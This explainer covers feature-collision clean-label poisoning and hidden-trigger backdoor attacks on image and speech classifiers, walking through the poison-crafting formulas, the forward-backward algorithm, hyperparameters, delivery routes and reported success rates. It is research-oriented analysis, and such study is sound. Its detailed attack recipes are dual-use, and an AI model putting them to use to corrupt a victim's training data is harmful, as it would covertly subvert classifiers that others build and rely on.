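# Feature-collision poisoning of image classifiers built on pretrained networks

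## Background: correctly labeled poisons and pretrained networks

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An image classifier learns from labeled photographs, and its builders often collect too many from the web to check one by one. An attacker who gets a few altered photographs into the collection can sometimes change what the finished classifier does. Feature-collision poisoning is unusual because it targets a single test photograph and the altered training images are correctly labeled.

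Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a particular photograph of an airplane as a frog. The attacker takes a photograph of a frog and changes its pixels slightly, so that a person still sees a frog but a pretrained neural network (one already trained on a large image collection) represents it internally almost exactly as it represents the airplane. The altered frog then enters the training set with the correct label, "frog". As the new classifier learns to give that label to the altered frog's internal representation, it tends to label the unaltered airplane photograph "frog" too, because its representation is nearly the same. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced this attack in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* and tried it on classes that included airplane and frog.

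The airplane photograph in this example is the target image, *t*, an unaltered test image that the attacker wants misclassified. The original frog photograph is the base image, *b*, and "frog" is the base class, the label that the attacker wants the target to receive. The altered frog is the poison, *p*. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the classifier gives the target the base-class label; any other wrong label counts as a failure. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) instead calls the frog side of such a pair the "targeted class", so "target" can refer to either the airplane side or the frog side, depending on the paper.

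An attack is clean-label if its training images still look correctly labeled to a person. Some of the more heavily altered poisons in the 2018 experiments barely fit this definition, but people are generally poor at spotting clean-label poisons. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an inspection study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this broad kind.

### Neighboring attacks

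The best-known way to fool a classifier is an evasion attack, which alters the test input until the unchanged model misclassifies it. This requires control over the input, which attackers often lack. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to catch a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot rewrite those emails, but can send others that may end up in the filter's training data. A University of Maryland page about the poisoning attack adds the case of a face-recognition gate where staff can ask people to take off hats and sunglasses. Poisoning suits such cases because it changes the classifier without altering the test input.

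Shafahi and colleagues point out that a poison can be regarded as an adversarial example, the kind of slightly altered image used in evasion attacks. The original classifier would label the altered frog an airplane. In a poisoning attack, though, the attacker adds the image to the training data instead of submitting it to the trained classifier.

An attacker who controlled the labels could simply add the airplane photograph to the training set, labeled "frog", and wait for the classifier to memorize it. This attack, called label flipping, fails when someone else assigns the labels, whether a human reviewer looking at each picture or an outside antivirus service labeling software samples. A clean-label poison must therefore still look like a frog, so that a labeler who doesn't work for the attacker will label it "frog".

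Backdoor attacks also plant images in the training data, but they teach the classifier to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. The attacker must again control the test input, because the trigger has to be added to any image they want misclassified. Han and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by the set of inputs they target, which is a single unmodified test image for a targeted attack and every input carrying the trigger for a backdoor.

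Backdoor attacks can use correctly labeled poisons, and Han and colleagues tested four that did. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places feature collision among attacks that change the image and keep the label, and most backdoors among attacks that may change both. Shafahi and colleagues write that the target gains a "backdoor" into the base class, but they mean this figuratively, since their attack has no trigger.

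Older poisoning attacks mostly tried to lower a model's overall accuracy, which its owner would soon notice. A targeted attack changes the prediction for its target but leaves nearly all others unchanged, so checking overall accuracy reveals little.

### Feature extractor and linear head

A neural network for image classification is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. All the layers before the final one form the feature extractor, *f*, which turns an image *x* into a feature vector *f*(*x*), a list of numbers that summarizes the image's content at a fairly abstract level. In InceptionV3, a widely reused network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, the feature vector has 2,048 entries.

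The final layer is the linear head. For each class *c* it holds a vector of weights *w*<sub>c</sub> and a constant *a*<sub>c</sub>, and it computes a score:

score<sub>c</sub>(*x*) = *w*<sub>c</sub> · *f*(*x*) + *a*<sub>c</sub>

The network predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order. With two classes, the feature vectors with equal scores form a flat surface called the decision boundary, with one predicted class on each side.

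The formula depends on the pixels only through *f*(*x*). If two images have the same feature vector, every linear head gives them the same scores, however different they look to a person. A feature collision is a pair of images that look different but have nearly the same feature vector. The attacker tries to make *p* and *t* such a pair.

The attack usually works even if the poison only nearly matches the target in feature space. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* states that once training has put the poison on the base-class side of the decision boundary, the target lands there too if it is closer to the poison in feature space than the poison is to the boundary.

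### Three training regimes

Training a good feature extractor takes a lot of data, so people commonly adapt one from a public network to their own task, which is called transfer learning. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) compared 16 networks on 12 image datasets using three training methods, and poisoning studies can be grouped by the same three methods.

In frozen-extractor training, the victim keeps the pretrained feature extractor's weights fixed and trains only a new linear head. Each image's feature vector therefore stays constant, so a collision that the attacker arranged beforehand remains when training ends. In this setting, Shafahi and colleagues report a 100% success rate with a single poison.

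End-to-end fine-tuning starts from the same kind of pretrained weights but updates every layer, so the feature extractor *f* changes during training. A poison that collides with the target under the attacker's *f* may therefore be far from it under the victim's final *f*.

Training from scratch also updates every layer, but starts from random weights. The victim has no pretrained extractor for the attacker to study, so the attacker has to compute the poison on another network and hope that it also works on the victim's. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which presents a later attack of the same family, acknowledges that this setting is harder for its attack and its predecessors because they were designed for transfer learning. *MetaPoison* (2020) likewise describes the earlier clean-label attacks as attacks on models pretrained on clean data and then fine-tuned on poisoned data.

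The names of the two regimes can mislead. Shafahi and colleagues call the first "transfer learning" and the second "end-to-end training", which sounds like training from scratch, although their end-to-end experiments begin with pretrained weights. Other researchers count both as transfer learning, and *Bullseye Polytope* calls the frozen version "linear transfer learning". A success rate for "transfer learning" therefore means little unless the reader knows which layers were trained. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) found that poisoning results are highly sensitive to variations in the testing set-up, and the training regime is the first such variation to check.

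### What the attacker knows and controls

A threat model describes what an attacker can do. In Shafahi and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can get one or more images into the training set but cannot control labels or alter the target at all. The attacker knows the victim's network and its weights, but not the other training data.

This is a white-box attack because the attacker knows the exact weights of the victim's feature extractor, which a black-box attacker would not have. Shafahi and colleagues defend this assumption on the ground that builders often use standard public networks as feature extractors. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, calls the scenario "quite realistic" for the same reason. In the comparison of 16 networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet, the standard photograph collection for pretraining, also did better on new tasks, with a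 correlation of 0.99 for frozen extractors and 0.96 for full fine-tuning. This lends the assumption some support, because it gives builders a reason to choose the same few strong networks and so gives an attacker a fair chance of guessing which one a victim uses.

The assumption that the attacker knows the victim's weights is harder to justify for end-to-end fine-tuning. The attacker can get the starting weights from a public network, but training then changes them.

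An attacker might deliver the poison by leaving it on a website for a program that gathers training data to pick up. The University of Maryland page also mentions malicious insiders and systems that accept data from unverified users. In one of its examples, a company asks employees to submit photographs for its face-recognition door, and an employee could submit a poisoned one. Han and colleagues cite a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset by buying expired internet domains that the dataset still pointed to. This makes delivery into very large scraped collections plausible, but it is weaker evidence about the small, hand-assembled sets on which people often train a linear head. Shafahi and colleagues did not test delivery, since they put the poisons into the training set themselves.

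The attacker cannot change the target but must have it in advance, because matching *f*(*t*) requires *t*. This is easy in the experiments, where the target is a file from the test set. It is harder in the face-recognition examples, because a camera at a security desk takes a new photograph each time, in different light and from a different angle, and a poison that collides with yesterday's photograph may not collide with today's. *Bullseye Polytope* implicitly acknowledges this difficulty by treating attacks on several target images at once as important for use against real systems.

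### Two precursors

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, had already altered training images invisibly and changed a network's answer on a separate test image. Their tool, the influence function, comes from statistics. It estimates how a trained model would change if one training example changed a little, without the cost of retraining the model for every possibility. For a training image *z* and a test image *z*<sub>test</sub>, they compute

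−∇<sub>θ</sub>*L*(*z*<sub>test</sub>)<sup>⊤</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇<sub>x</sub>∇<sub>θ</sub>*L*(*z*)

where *L* is the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), θ stands for the model's weights and *H* is the curvature of the average training loss. Read from the right, the formula traces how a change in the pixels of *z* alters its pull on the weights, how far the weights then shift, and what the shift does to the error on the test image. The attack moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises that error, retrains, and repeats this 100 times.

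They tested it on a frozen Inception network with a linear head that separated dogs from fish, trained on 900 images of each. The clean classifier got 591 of 600 test images right. Altering one of the 1,800 training images, chosen separately for each test image, flipped the answer on 335 of the 591, or 57%. Altering two images raised this to 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one of the 591. In another trial, closer to the problem of the security-desk camera, altering a single training image flipped the answer on 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog in various poses.

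Koh and Liang required each altered image to keep the same 8-bit representation as the original, so the two become identical once rounded to whole pixel values. Taken literally, this requirement means that saving the poison as an ordinary 8-bit image file would erase it. Shafahi and colleagues, who reused the network and the dog-and-fish task, describe the limit as 2 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, which is looser and would let the changes survive saving.

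Koh and Liang's method pushes a training image in whatever direction makes the model overfit to the attacker's advantage, rather than toward a collision with the target. StingRay, an attack presented in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018), is much closer to the later attack in *Poison Frogs!*, and the two papers share two authors, Suciu and Dumitraș. StingRay starts from images that already carry the desired label and lie close to the target in the network's deeper layers, then alters them to bring them closer still. The attacker does not control the labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, StingRay succeeded against 70% of 100 targets with an average of 16 poisons, even though every layer of the network could change during training. However, the desired label was always the classifier's second guess, which is an easier goal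 than an arbitrary label. Accuracy also fell to 97% of its former level, because other test images that resembled the target were misclassified too.

The larger reservation is that StingRay's attacker, in these experiments, influences which images the network trains on together, which an attacker who leaves a picture on a website cannot do. Networks train on minibatches, small groups of images that each produce one update of the weights. Suciu and colleagues took a network that they had already trained and updated it with minibatches of 32 images, of which 4, 16 or all 32 were poisons. Shafahi and colleagues object that poisons must therefore fill at least 12.5% of every minibatch, and contrast this with their own budget of under 0.1%. The objection is fair, but the first figure is a share of each minibatch and the second is a share of the whole training set. Sixteen poisons are only about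 0.03% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Also, 12.5% was the smallest share that Suciu and colleagues tried, not a proven minimum. Shafahi and colleagues do not assume that the attacker can influence the minibatches, and let ordinary training distribute the poisons among them.

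## How a poison image is computed

Shafahi and colleagues combine the two requirements for a poison, looking like the base image and colliding with the target, in one formula:

*p* = argmin<sub>x</sub> ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

Here argmin<sub>x</sub> means the image *x* that makes the rest of the line as small as possible. The double bars with the exponent denote a squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in two lists of numbers.

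The feature term, ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖², falls to zero when the feature vectors of *x* and *t* collide exactly. The pixel penalty, β‖*x* − *b*‖², grows as the pixels of *x* depart from those of the base image. The attacker chooses β to set how much pixel change is acceptable for a closer collision. With β = 0, the target itself is a solution, but a labeler would call that image an airplane. With a very large β, the solution is practically the unaltered base image, which is harmless. Shafahi and colleagues tune β between these extremes until the poison looks realistic enough to fool an unsuspecting observer.

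The attacker needs only the feature extractor *f*, the target and the base image to compute the poison, so they can finish before the victim has collected the other training images or trained the linear head. Koh and Liang's influence formula, by contrast, depends on the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. However, the collision formula does not account for changes to *f* during the victim's training.

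### The algorithm

Shafahi and colleagues minimize the formula by forward-backward splitting, a general method that handles a sum of two functions by taking a separate step for each. Goldstein, Studer and Baraniuk (2014), in *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting with a FASTA Implementation*, had reviewed the method four years earlier, and Goldstein and Studer are also among the authors of *Poison Frogs!*

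The search starts at the base image, or at a base image into which the attacker has already blended a faint watermark of the target. In each iteration *i*, a forward step first moves the image toward the target's features:

x̂<sub>i</sub> = *x*<sub>i−1</sub> − λ∇<sub>x</sub>*L*<sub>p</sub>(*x*<sub>i−1</sub>), where *L*<sub>p</sub>(*x*) = ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖²

The gradient, ∇<sub>x</sub>*L*<sub>p</sub>, gives the rate at which the feature term would grow if each pixel value increased. Subtracting λ times the gradient from the image, where λ is a small learning rate, therefore brings the features closer together. Backpropagation computes the gradient as in ordinary training, but the attacker changes the image and keeps the network's weights fixed. An attacker who does not know the victim's network can run the same search against several networks at once.

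A backward step then pulls the result toward the base image:

*x*<sub>i</sub> = (x̂<sub>i</sub> + λβ*b*) / (1 + λβ)

This is a weighted average of x̂<sub>i</sub> and *b*. It follows from the general definition of a backward step, which Goldstein and colleagues give for any penalty *g* as the *x* that minimizes

λ*g*(*x*) + ½‖*x* − x̂‖²

The result lowers the penalty without straying far from the point that the forward step reached. Take *g*(*x*) = (β/2)‖*x* − *b*‖². At the minimum the derivative is zero:

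λβ(*x* − *b*) + (*x* − x̂) = 0

Collecting the terms in *x* gives (1 + λβ)*x* = x̂ + λβ*b*, and dividing by 1 + λβ gives the published update.

The penalty in this derivation is half the one in the original formula. Differentiating the full penalty, β‖*x* − *b*‖², gives an extra factor of 2, so the update would contain 2λβ instead of the published λβ. This difference does not change what the attack can do, because the attacker tunes β anyway. It matters only when someone copies a value of β from one implementation to another.

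If a pixel value is 100 in the base image, the first forward step raises it to 104, and λβ = 0.25, then the backward step gives (104 + 0.25 × 100) / 1.25 = 103.2, so the pixel keeps four-fifths of its change. If every later forward step also added 4, the value would be 105.76 after the second iteration and would gradually approach 116, where the backward step cancels each increase. The penalty therefore sets no fixed limit on how far a pixel can move from its base value. Pixels that strongly affect the features change more in each forward step and settle farther from their base values.

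An ordinary gradient step on the penalty could overshoot. With λβ = 3, it would move the pixel from 104 past its base value to 92, whereas the backward step moves it to 101. The backward step takes a weighted average of the two images, so its result always lies between them, however large β is. Goldstein and colleagues note that the step size needed for stability therefore depends on the curvature of the function in the forward step and not on the penalty.

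The guarantee that the method converges assumes that both terms of the objective are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The feature term of a deep network is not convex, so the search may end at a poison that is not the best possible. This is not a major problem in practice, because the attacker can measure the distance between *f*(*p*) and *f*(*t*) to check whether the collision is close enough.

### Choosing β and deciding when to stop

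The photographs in the dog-and-fish experiment had different sizes, and a large photograph contributes more squared differences to the pixel penalty than a small one. Shafahi and colleagues therefore computed β separately for each base image:

β = β<sub>0</sub> · 2048² / (dim<sub>b</sub>)², with β<sub>0</sub> = 0.25

Here 2,048 is the length of the feature vector, and dim<sub>b</sub> is the dimension of the base image. If dim<sub>b</sub> counts every pixel value, a color photograph of 300 by 300 pixels, with three values per pixel, has a dimension of 270,000, and β is about 0.000014.

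Under that reading, doubling the width and height of a photograph quadruples the number of squared differences but divides β by 16, so the same average change per pixel adds only a quarter as much to the penalty. This fits Shafahi and colleagues' observation that the attack works from any base image but needs fewer iterations when the base has a higher resolution. A larger image also gives the attacker more pixel values to adjust, so the scaling of β may not be the only reason.

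The search ended after 1,000 iterations, or earlier if the feature vectors of the poison and the target came within a distance of 3. Shafahi and colleagues chose 3 because it was the smallest distance in feature space between any two training images. A run that stops at the iteration limit may leave the poison farther from the target than this.

Their attacker could not have calculated this threshold, because the threat model rules out access to the training data, but could probably get a usable estimate from a separate collection of dog and fish photographs. The value 3 would not carry over to another network, because its features can have a different scale. For a single-poison experiment on a small CIFAR-10 network, Shafahi and colleagues used β = 0.1 and 12,000 iterations.

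Poisons for five different fish were made from the same photograph of a dog. To a person, all five look like the original dog, even though the search moved each toward a different fish in feature space.

### Clipping each pixel

Because the pixel penalty adds up squared changes, it permits large changes in a few places. Changing one pixel value by 100 adds the same penalty as changing 10,000 values by 1. A small β also permits large changes everywhere. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a collision poison made from a photograph of a cat, and the cat is unrecognizable in the poison. They point out that the original attack did not enforce a bound on pixel changes, despite its "clean-label" name.

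The supplement to *Poison Frogs!* contains a variant that does enforce one. It drops the penalty and minimizes the feature term alone:

*p* = argmin<sub>x</sub> ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² subject to ‖*x* − *b*‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε

The symbol ‖·‖<sub>∞</sub> stands for the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε, the perturbation bound, limits that change. After each forward step, the algorithm clips any value that has changed by more than ε to the nearest permitted value. A value that rose from 100 to 104 goes back to 102 if ε = 2 but stays at 104 if ε = 8.

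Clipping is also a kind of backward step. Goldstein and colleagues treat a hard constraint as a penalty that is zero for permitted images and infinite for all others, so the backward step gives the nearest permitted image. The penalty and clipping versions of the attack therefore use the same algorithm. In each iteration, the penalty version moves every altered pixel partway back to its original value, whereas clipping changes only pixels that have passed the bound.

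Shafahi and colleagues set ε = 2 to match Koh and Liang, and their attack on the frozen network kept its 100% success rate. A common bound also allows fair comparisons between attacks. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* had compared its clipped attack with the penalized collision, which Schwarzschild and colleagues consider an unfair comparison. They clip the collision in their own benchmark, and Han and colleagues also set a hard bound on added perturbations in their 2026 threat model.

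### Why collisions exist

Shafahi and colleagues attribute collisions to the complexity and nonlinearity of *f*. Collisions may also be possible because an image has far more pixel values than features. If *f* were linear, with each feature a weighted sum of pixel values, matching the target's 2,048 features would mean solving 2,048 equations in 270,000 unknowns. Such a system normally has infinitely many solutions, but most look nothing like the base image, so having more pixel values than features doesn't guarantee a solution close to it.

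A poison image can plausibly match the target's features while staying close to the base image, because small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose that one feature responds to each of the 270,000 pixel values with a weight of either 0.001 or -0.001. Changing every value by 2 in the direction that raises the feature increases it by 540. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically shifting it by about 1. The attacker has to control all 2,048 features at once, which leaves less freedom than this example suggests. A real network is also only approximately linear over small changes, which is one reason the search takes many short steps.

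Adversarial examples exploit the same sensitivity to small, coordinated changes, and researchers computed feature collisions for use at test time before anyone used them as poisons. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015), Sabour, Cao and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to one photograph can make its internal representation mimic that of a second, the target image. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they searched for an image with a similar representation at a chosen layer while limiting the largest change to any pixel. This is essentially the clipped attack. Pictures reconstructed from the altered representations resembled the target image, which suggests that the match goes well beyond the predicted label. The method in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) also follows the gradient of a Euclidean distance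 between representations, at any layer the attacker chooses.

Matching the target's whole feature vector puts the poison, an altered picture of a frog, next to the particular airplane the attacker wants misclassified. An ordinary evasion attack only has to push the frog picture across the decision boundary, so the result can lie anywhere in the airplane region. Such an image could easily fail as a poison. Training would move the boundary to put the altered frog back among the frogs, but the target might be far away and keep its airplane label.

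A collision poison is an adversarial example made from the base image, so a victim who trains on it unknowingly does something like adversarial training. In that defense, builders add correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data so that the classifier learns to resist them. Shafahi and colleagues observe that training on the poison makes the network more robust to frogs altered to imitate airplanes, but as a side effect the network labels the unaltered airplane a frog.

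### Collisions with an image that carries a trigger

The target in the formula need not be an ordinary photograph. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, replaced it with a photograph carrying a trigger, a small square of random colors. They paste the square onto a photograph *s* from the class that they want the classifier to get wrong, call the result s̃, and compute a clipped collision with it:

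*p* = argmin<sub>x</sub> ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(s̃)‖² subject to ‖*x* − *b*‖<sub>∞</sub> < ε

The poison looks like the base image and does not contain the square, so inspecting the training data does not reveal the trigger. The attacker shows it only at test time, by pasting it onto a new photograph. Saha and colleagues call the poisons' own class the "target category", which is the reverse of the usage in *Poison Frogs!*

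One such poison might work only for one photograph with the square in one position. To make poisons work for unseen photographs and any position, Saha and colleagues computed them in batches of 100. In each iteration, they drew 100 photographs of the class under attack and pasted the square at a random place on each. They then paired every poison with a different patched photograph, preferring pairs that were already close in feature space. A gradient step moved each poison toward its paired photograph, and clipping kept it within ε = 16 of its base image. Because the pairings change in every iteration, the poisons approach the whole cluster of patched photographs rather than any single photograph. A batch took 5,000 iterations, or about five minutes on one graphics processor.

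They tested the poisons on AlexNet, an older image network, freezing every layer except a new final one trained to separate two ImageNet classes. From 400 poisons they kept the 100 with the closest collisions and added them to 800 clean images of the base class. Over ten random pairs of classes, average accuracy on patched photographs fell from 98.7% with a clean model to 43.7% with a poisoned one, although the patch covered less than 2% of the picture. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.3% to 98.2%.

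With 400 poisons, accuracy on patched photographs fell to 21.4%. An older backdoor attack, which adds mislabeled photographs with the visible square to the training set, reduced it to 22.3% with the same number of poisons, so hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack in this test. The perturbation bound also made little difference, with accuracies of 46.0% at ε = 8 and 42.2% at ε = 32. The size of the square mattered far more, with accuracy at 63.0% for a square 15 pixels wide and 11.8% for one 60 pixels wide, though Saha and colleagues acknowledge that a large square can cover the object.

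The attack can be much less effective outside these two-class tests. With 400 poisons, Saha and colleagues had a success rate of 69.3% when they trained a final layer for 20 classes, and 36% on a 1,000-class classifier. When they made the poisons collide at an earlier layer, the attack was weaker if the victim trained more layers. The victim's accuracy on patched photographs was 50.4% after training one layer and 64.6% after training three. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 69% success in their own CIFAR-10 version of the attack, but as little as 18% after they switched the victim to ResNet-18, a more modern network. *Sleeper Agent* (2021), which presents a later hidden-trigger attack, reports that the collision method does not work on models trained from scratch.

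*DRL-CLBA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the trigger-aimed collision to speech classifiers, which recognize spoken keywords, speakers or emotions. The trigger is a single-frequency tone. A steganography network, which hides one recording inside another, embeds the tone differently in each recording. The attacker alters correctly labeled recordings of the base class until their feature vectors approach that of a recording containing the trigger.

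Instead of following a gradient, Huang and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial which actions earn a high reward. The network proposes a small change to the recording, receives the new feature distance and proposes the next change. Its reward at each step is

−*k*<sub>1</sub>‖*h*(*x*) − *h*\*‖ − *k*<sub>2</sub>‖*x* − *b*‖ + *k*<sub>3</sub> · [1 if the classifier still assigns *x* to the base class, otherwise 0]

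where *h* is the feature extractor, *h*\* is the anchor, *b* is the original recording and the *k*'s are constants. The parts with *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> correspond to the feature term and the closeness penalty of the image attack, with plain distances in place of squared ones. A projection after each step also keeps the recording within a fixed bound.

The bonus, *k*<sub>3</sub>, has no counterpart in the image attack and partly works against collision, because an exact collision would give the poison the same label as the anchor. Even so, removing it lowered the success rate on one network from 88.12% to 74.78%. Removing the closeness penalty raised the success rate by about one point at most on four networks, but lowered accuracy on ordinary recordings by roughly 3 to 4.5 points on each.

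Huang and colleagues argue that the method suits attackers who cannot obtain gradients from the victim's network. But the attacker still needs feature vectors, which a service that returns only predicted labels would not supply. In practice, the attacker uses a substitute network whose internal values they can read.

Huang and colleagues poisoned 0.8% of the training data and tested 28 combinations of seven datasets and four networks. The share of recordings containing the trigger that received the base-class label ranged from 72.17%, for emotion recognition in Chinese, to 93.15%, for keyword recognition. Accuracy on ordinary recordings never fell by more than 1.7 percentage points. These figures come from the tables in *DRL-CLBA* because some averages in its text do not match the tables. For example, the text gives an average of 90.12% for the keyword dataset LibriKWS-20, but the four table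 entries average 87.66%.

The reinforcement-learning method outperformed five other attacks in all 28 combinations. One of those attacks, CSSBA, also hides its trigger by steganography but computes the collision with gradients. It trailed by 8 to 44 points. These results do not establish that reinforcement learning is generally the better search method. In a separate test on one network, TUAPBA, another gradient-based attack, was ahead after 40 steps, at 56.47% against 46.78%, and slightly ahead after 60. The reinforcement-learning method led only at 80 and 100 steps, reaching 83.45% at 100.

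Poisons computed on one network and used against another succeeded in 77% to 84% of cases, compared with 88% to 91% when the two networks were the same. Fine-tuning the poisoned models on AudioMNIST, another keyword dataset, weakened the backdoor without removing it. After 40 passes through the data, the success rate was still about 60% on one network and above 65% on another.

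## Why one poison can be enough when the feature extractor is frozen

Shafahi and colleagues ran a separate attack against every image in a test set to measure how reliably a collision leads to a wrong label when the victim trains only a linear head.

### The dog-and-fish experiment

Shafahi and colleagues froze every layer of InceptionV3 except the last and trained a new head to separate dogs from fish, using 900 ImageNet photographs of each class. They removed test photographs that also appeared in the training set, because an attacker could use such a duplicate as both base and target, which makes poisoning trivial. The remaining test set had 698 dogs and 401 fish.

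Each of the 1,099 trials used a different test photograph as the target and another, from the opposite class, as the base. A single poison was computed and added to the 1,800 clean training images, and the head was then trained from random weights for 100 epochs (passes through the data). Some attacks went from fish to dog and others from dog to fish.

All 1,099 attacks succeeded. The poisoned heads gave the wrong label a median probability of 99.6%. Test accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 at worst. On 1,099 images, 0.2 points is about two extra errors, and one of them may be the target itself.

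The count very slightly overstates the attack's success, because a clean head with 99.5% accuracy already mislabels five or six of the test images, and with only two classes, a mislabeled target already has the base-class label. Any error on the target also counts as a success when there are only two classes. Shafahi and colleagues therefore added 900 photographs of cats and attacked 100 randomly chosen targets on the resulting three-class task. Every attack again succeeded with one poison, and accuracy on clean test images was 96.4%. The clipped attack at ε = 2 matched the 100% rate on the two-class task, so the result does not depend on conspicuous changes to the base image.

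Koh and Liang's 57% on the same task is only roughly comparable, because they modified an image already in the training set and limited the pixel changes differently. Still, their attack used the same frozen features, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from making the poison's feature vector close to the target's.

### How fitting the poison moves the target

With two classes, the head can be described by a single weight vector *w*, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and the sign of the score determines the predicted class. The scores of the poison and the target differ by *w* · (*f*(*p*) − *f*(*t*)). The size of this difference is at most the length of *w* times the distance between the two feature vectors, so the scores stay close when the feature vectors nearly match.

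Suppose the poison is a dog image altered to have the features of the target fish. A clean head would classify it as a fish, which produces a large error because its label is "dog", so training moves the boundary to correct the error. The target fish is not in the training set, so its correct label does not counteract this shift. Han and colleagues still describe the attack this way in 2026, saying that a boundary that accommodates the poisons also places the target in their class.

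The high confidence fits this explanation. Training reduces the error on the poison almost to zero, which requires the classifier to give "dog" a high probability. The target has nearly the same features, so it gets nearly the same probability.

Shafahi and colleagues measured the change in the boundary by comparing the weight vectors of heads trained with and without the poison. The angle between them averaged 23 degrees. Most of the turn happened in the first epoch, which suggests that the attack could succeed even if the victim chose poor training settings. (When they retrained every layer instead, the boundary hardly turned.)

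The weight vector can turn by 23 degrees with only two extra errors in 1,099 because the feature space has 2,048 dimensions. If the change in the weights is perpendicular to the old weight vector, this angle makes it about 42% as long as that vector. But the change can point in a direction in which the feature vectors of ordinary dog and fish photographs have only a small component, so their scores stay almost the same.

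Part of the angle may also come from the heads' random starting weights rather than the poison, since training may leave some of that randomness in place where the training images do not constrain the weights. Two clean heads with different starting weights could therefore also differ by some angle, but Shafahi and colleagues do not report one.

### More weights than training images

Shafahi and colleagues attribute their 100% success rate to their small training set and warn that such a rate is not generally possible in transfer learning. The head had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so fitting the labels amounts to solving 1,801 equations in 2,048 unknowns. Such a system has many solutions, so the head can fit every training image, including a dog image with the features of a fish.

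"Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks" also requires that no image appear twice. The condition actually needed is stricter: the feature vectors must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With 1,801 vectors of 2,048 entries each, this would normally hold.

For the three-class task, Shafahi and colleagues count 2,048 weights per class, or 6,144 in total, against 2,701 examples, and suggest that extra classes can help the attacker by adding weights. This count is less convincing because each image now has three scores, so fitting a chosen value for every score would mean satisfying 8,103 equations, more than the number of weights. Correct classification is easier, since it only requires the right score to be the highest, and the head achieved it. They report a training loss below 0.00001 and no misclassified training images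 in any of these experiments.

Even if the head can fit the poison, the attack may fail, because the head must also assign the poison's label to the target. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested feature collision on a frozen ResNet-18 with a new head trained on 250 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Poisons made up 1% of the training set. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 features, so the head has 5,120 weights for 2,500 images, which meets the condition in *Poison Frogs!*. Yet the attack succeeded much less often against some targets than against others. Either the head did not fit every poison, or it fitted some of them without also assigning their label to the target.

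### A worked example with a least-squares head

A simplified head shows how the number of poisons, the clean training images and the target's original score combine. The derivation below is an illustration, since real classification heads normally minimize cross-entropy, which has no equally simple solution. It assumes a head that minimizes squared error, with the label +1 for the target's true class and −1 for the base class:

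Σ<sub>i</sub> (*w* · *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − *y*<sub>i</sub>)² + λ‖*w*‖²

The sum runs over the training images *x*<sub>i</sub> with labels *y*<sub>i</sub>. The last term is a penalty that discourages large weights, and λ now sets its strength (it is unrelated to the attacker's learning rate). Let *F* be the matrix with one clean feature vector in each row, and let *A* = *F*<sup>⊤</sup>*F* + λ*I*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives the clean weights:

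*w*<sub>0</sub> = *A*<sup>−1</sup>*F*<sup>⊤</sup>*y*

The target's clean score is *m* = *w*<sub>0</sub> · *f*(*t*), which is positive if the clean head classifies the target correctly.

Now add *k* poisons that collide exactly with the target, so each has the feature vector *f*(*t*) and the label −1. Let *s* be the target's new score. Every poison has the same score, so each has an error of 1 + *s*, and the derivative is zero when

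*Aw* = *F*<sup>⊤</sup>*y* − *k*(1 + *s*)*f*(*t*)

Multiplying both sides by *f*(*t*)<sup>⊤</sup>*A*<sup>−1</sup> turns this into an equation for the score alone:

*s* = *m* − *kh*(1 + *s*), where *h* = *f*(*t*)<sup>⊤</sup>*A*<sup>−1</sup>*f*(*t*)

Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*m* − *kh*) / (1 + *kh*)

When *k* is greater than *m*/*h*, the score becomes negative and the target gets the base-class label. As *k* grows, the score approaches −1, the poisons' label, and never goes below it.

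The number *h*, called the leverage in statistics, measures how strongly one training image with the target's features can move the target's score. Its inverse can be read as the amount of clean evidence that holds the score in place. If 20 clean images had exactly the target's feature vector, all others had feature vectors perpendicular to it, and the penalty were negligible, *h* would be 1/20, or 0.05. If those 20 images all had the label +1, *m* would be 1, and the attacker would need more than 20 poisons because the head would in effect be taking a majority vote.

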